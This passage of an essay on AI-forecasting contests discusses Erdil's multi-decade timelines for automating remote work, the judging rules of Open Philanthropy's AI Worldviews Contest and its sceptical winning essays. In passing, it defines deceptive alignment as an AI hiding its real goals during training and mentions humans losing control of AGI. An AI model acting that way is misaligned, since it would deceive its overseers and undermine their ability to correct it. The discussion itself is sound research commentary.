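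Besiroglu was probably also one of the contest judges, since one judge's portrait file was named "tamay". If so, at least one judge was willing to question the usual vocabulary at the time, or became willing within three years.

### What did the authors do next?

Erdil went on to work at Epoch AI, and then he and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and steven0461 worked on AISafety.info. At least two of the four winning authors later worked on reducing the risks of AI, while Erdil came to disagree with much of that field.

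In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) complained that people in AI treated timelines of one to ten years as "a 'default position' that one has to present arguments against". His own median estimate was that AI would be able to do all remote work in about 20 years, and he gave about a 30% chance of this happening within ten.

Erdil started by estimating what that work was worth. Jobs that people could do from home paid about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output. Multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion, and he lowered this to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer such jobs. If the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. He expected the growth to slow, as it had for internet companies. Their revenue doubled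 ten times in the 1990s, but after inflation it had doubled at most twice more since 2000.

People with shorter timelines often expect AI to avoid such a slowdown by improving its own software, even without many more chips. Erdil replied that AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, so a million simulated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. He conceded that his arguments on this point were "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, software progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubled.

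He still thought explosive growth was plausible once AI had automated much of the economy and could help build chips and factories as well as write software. This fits *Hyperbolic takeoff* fairly well, because in that model AI reinvests everything it produces, which could include hardware.

Erdil disagreed with AI safety researchers about more than dates. Patel introduced him and Besiroglu as thinking that "the whole 'alignment' framing is wrong", where alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Erdil and a colleague also questioned the habit of treating utopia and extinction as the only likely outcomes. Erdil and Besiroglu's company gives them a commercial interest in automation, but it isn't clear that this would lead them to forecast 20 years rather than five.

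The title of Patel's interview refers to 30 years, which makes Erdil sound more sceptical than he was. When Patel asked when AI would be able to do everything a remote worker can, Erdil said around 2045, which was 20 years away. Besiroglu expected it about 20% sooner.

Erdil no longer seems to disagree much with the 2020 baseline. In 2022, his outside view gave a median wait of about 220 years for the next growth phase. By 2025, he expected AI to take over remote work around 2045 and American economic growth to exceed 5% a year around 2055 to 2060. The growth forecast is the closer of the two to a forecast of transformative AI, and it nearly matches the Bio Anchors median of 2055. He still disagreed with most people in AI because their timelines had also become shorter.

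### What if a contest pays for disagreement?

Open Philanthropy held its AI Worldviews Contest in 2023 to look for mistakes in its own thinking. When it announced the plan, Open Philanthropy (2022) said it wanted to "continually test our arguments about AI". It was following the Future Fund, another foundation, which had offered prizes for challenges to its own basic assumptions.

Entrants had to address either how likely AGI was by the start of 2043 or, if AGI arrived by 2070, how likely an existential catastrophe was because people lost control of it. Open Philanthropy published its judges' estimates in advance, which ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for such a catastrophe. Two thirds of the mark depended on whether an essay raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one third on whether it clarified the concepts involved.

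Open Philanthropy's judges had to ask whether an essay had changed their minds, which tests whether an argument can persuade someone who disagrees with it. An essay that confirmed everything a judge believed would have struggled there, but a judge in the Metaculus contest could give it full marks if it was original and well written. Open Philanthropy also published its judges' starting opinions, so outsiders could see in advance which conclusions would challenge them.

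Erdil's formula in *Phase transitions and AGI* gives a 7–8% chance that a new growth phase begins by 2043. This is slightly below the most sceptical judge's figure for AGI, so the essay would have been a natural challenge to the panel. It was ineligible because he had published it before September 2022.

Unlike Metaculus, Open Philanthropy kept its judges anonymous so that nobody could tailor an essay to one judge's known beliefs. Entrants could still write for the panel as a whole, because the foundation told them that its published work broadly represented the judges' views.

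Open Philanthropy chose six winners from the 135 submissions, and at least four of the winning titles state a reassuring conclusion. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets weren't expecting advanced AI within 30 years. David Wheaton put the default chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI hides its real goals during training, below 1%. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution provides no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden gain in AI abilities that outpaces existing safety methods. Michael Cohen thought that AI trained to imitate people would probably not threaten humanity's survival.

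These writers shared most of their vocabulary with the people they were trying to persuade. Open Philanthropy also encouraged entrants to post their essays on the EA Forum and LessWrong, where Metaculus had planned to publicise its own winners. Writers can address those readers without agreeing with them, so the audience of the Metaculus contest is poor evidence about its winners' conclusions, and the marking rules probably matter more.

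For the same reason, the winners of the Open Philanthropy contest don't show what most entrants believed. Schukraft, who announced the results, told readers not to be surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the foundation's staff, because the judges had looked for the best challenges to their views. He added that he wouldn't interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton".

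This modest effect is hard to interpret. The judges may have already considered the best objections, or they may have been reluctant to give up a view that guided their work. Comparing how much the judges changed their views in response to reassuring essays and alarming ones of similar quality would help distinguish these explanations. Readers couldn't make that comparison because the announcement of the winners gave no new probabilities.

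Open Philanthropy also fixed the basic questions. Entrants could argue that AGI was unlikely by 2043 or unlikely to escape control, but an essay saying that the foundation should worry about something else would have been off topic. Entrants had some room to criticise the terms, since essays could earn marks for clarifying concepts. The organisers called AGI "a notoriously thorny concept" and welcomed essays about related ideas such as transformative AI.

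### Disagreeing isn't the same as being right

If the usual forecast is 2055, forecasts of 2035 and 2150 both differ from it, and at least one of them is badly wrong. Open Philanthropy warned that its judges didn't endorse every conclusion in the winning essays. The judges sometimes liked an essay because it made a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, which made the argument easier to answer. They could also easily imagine another panel choosing different winners.

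Short-term forecasts haven't yet shown which side deserves more trust. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland compared people who had predicted AI progress during 2025 and found that those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.
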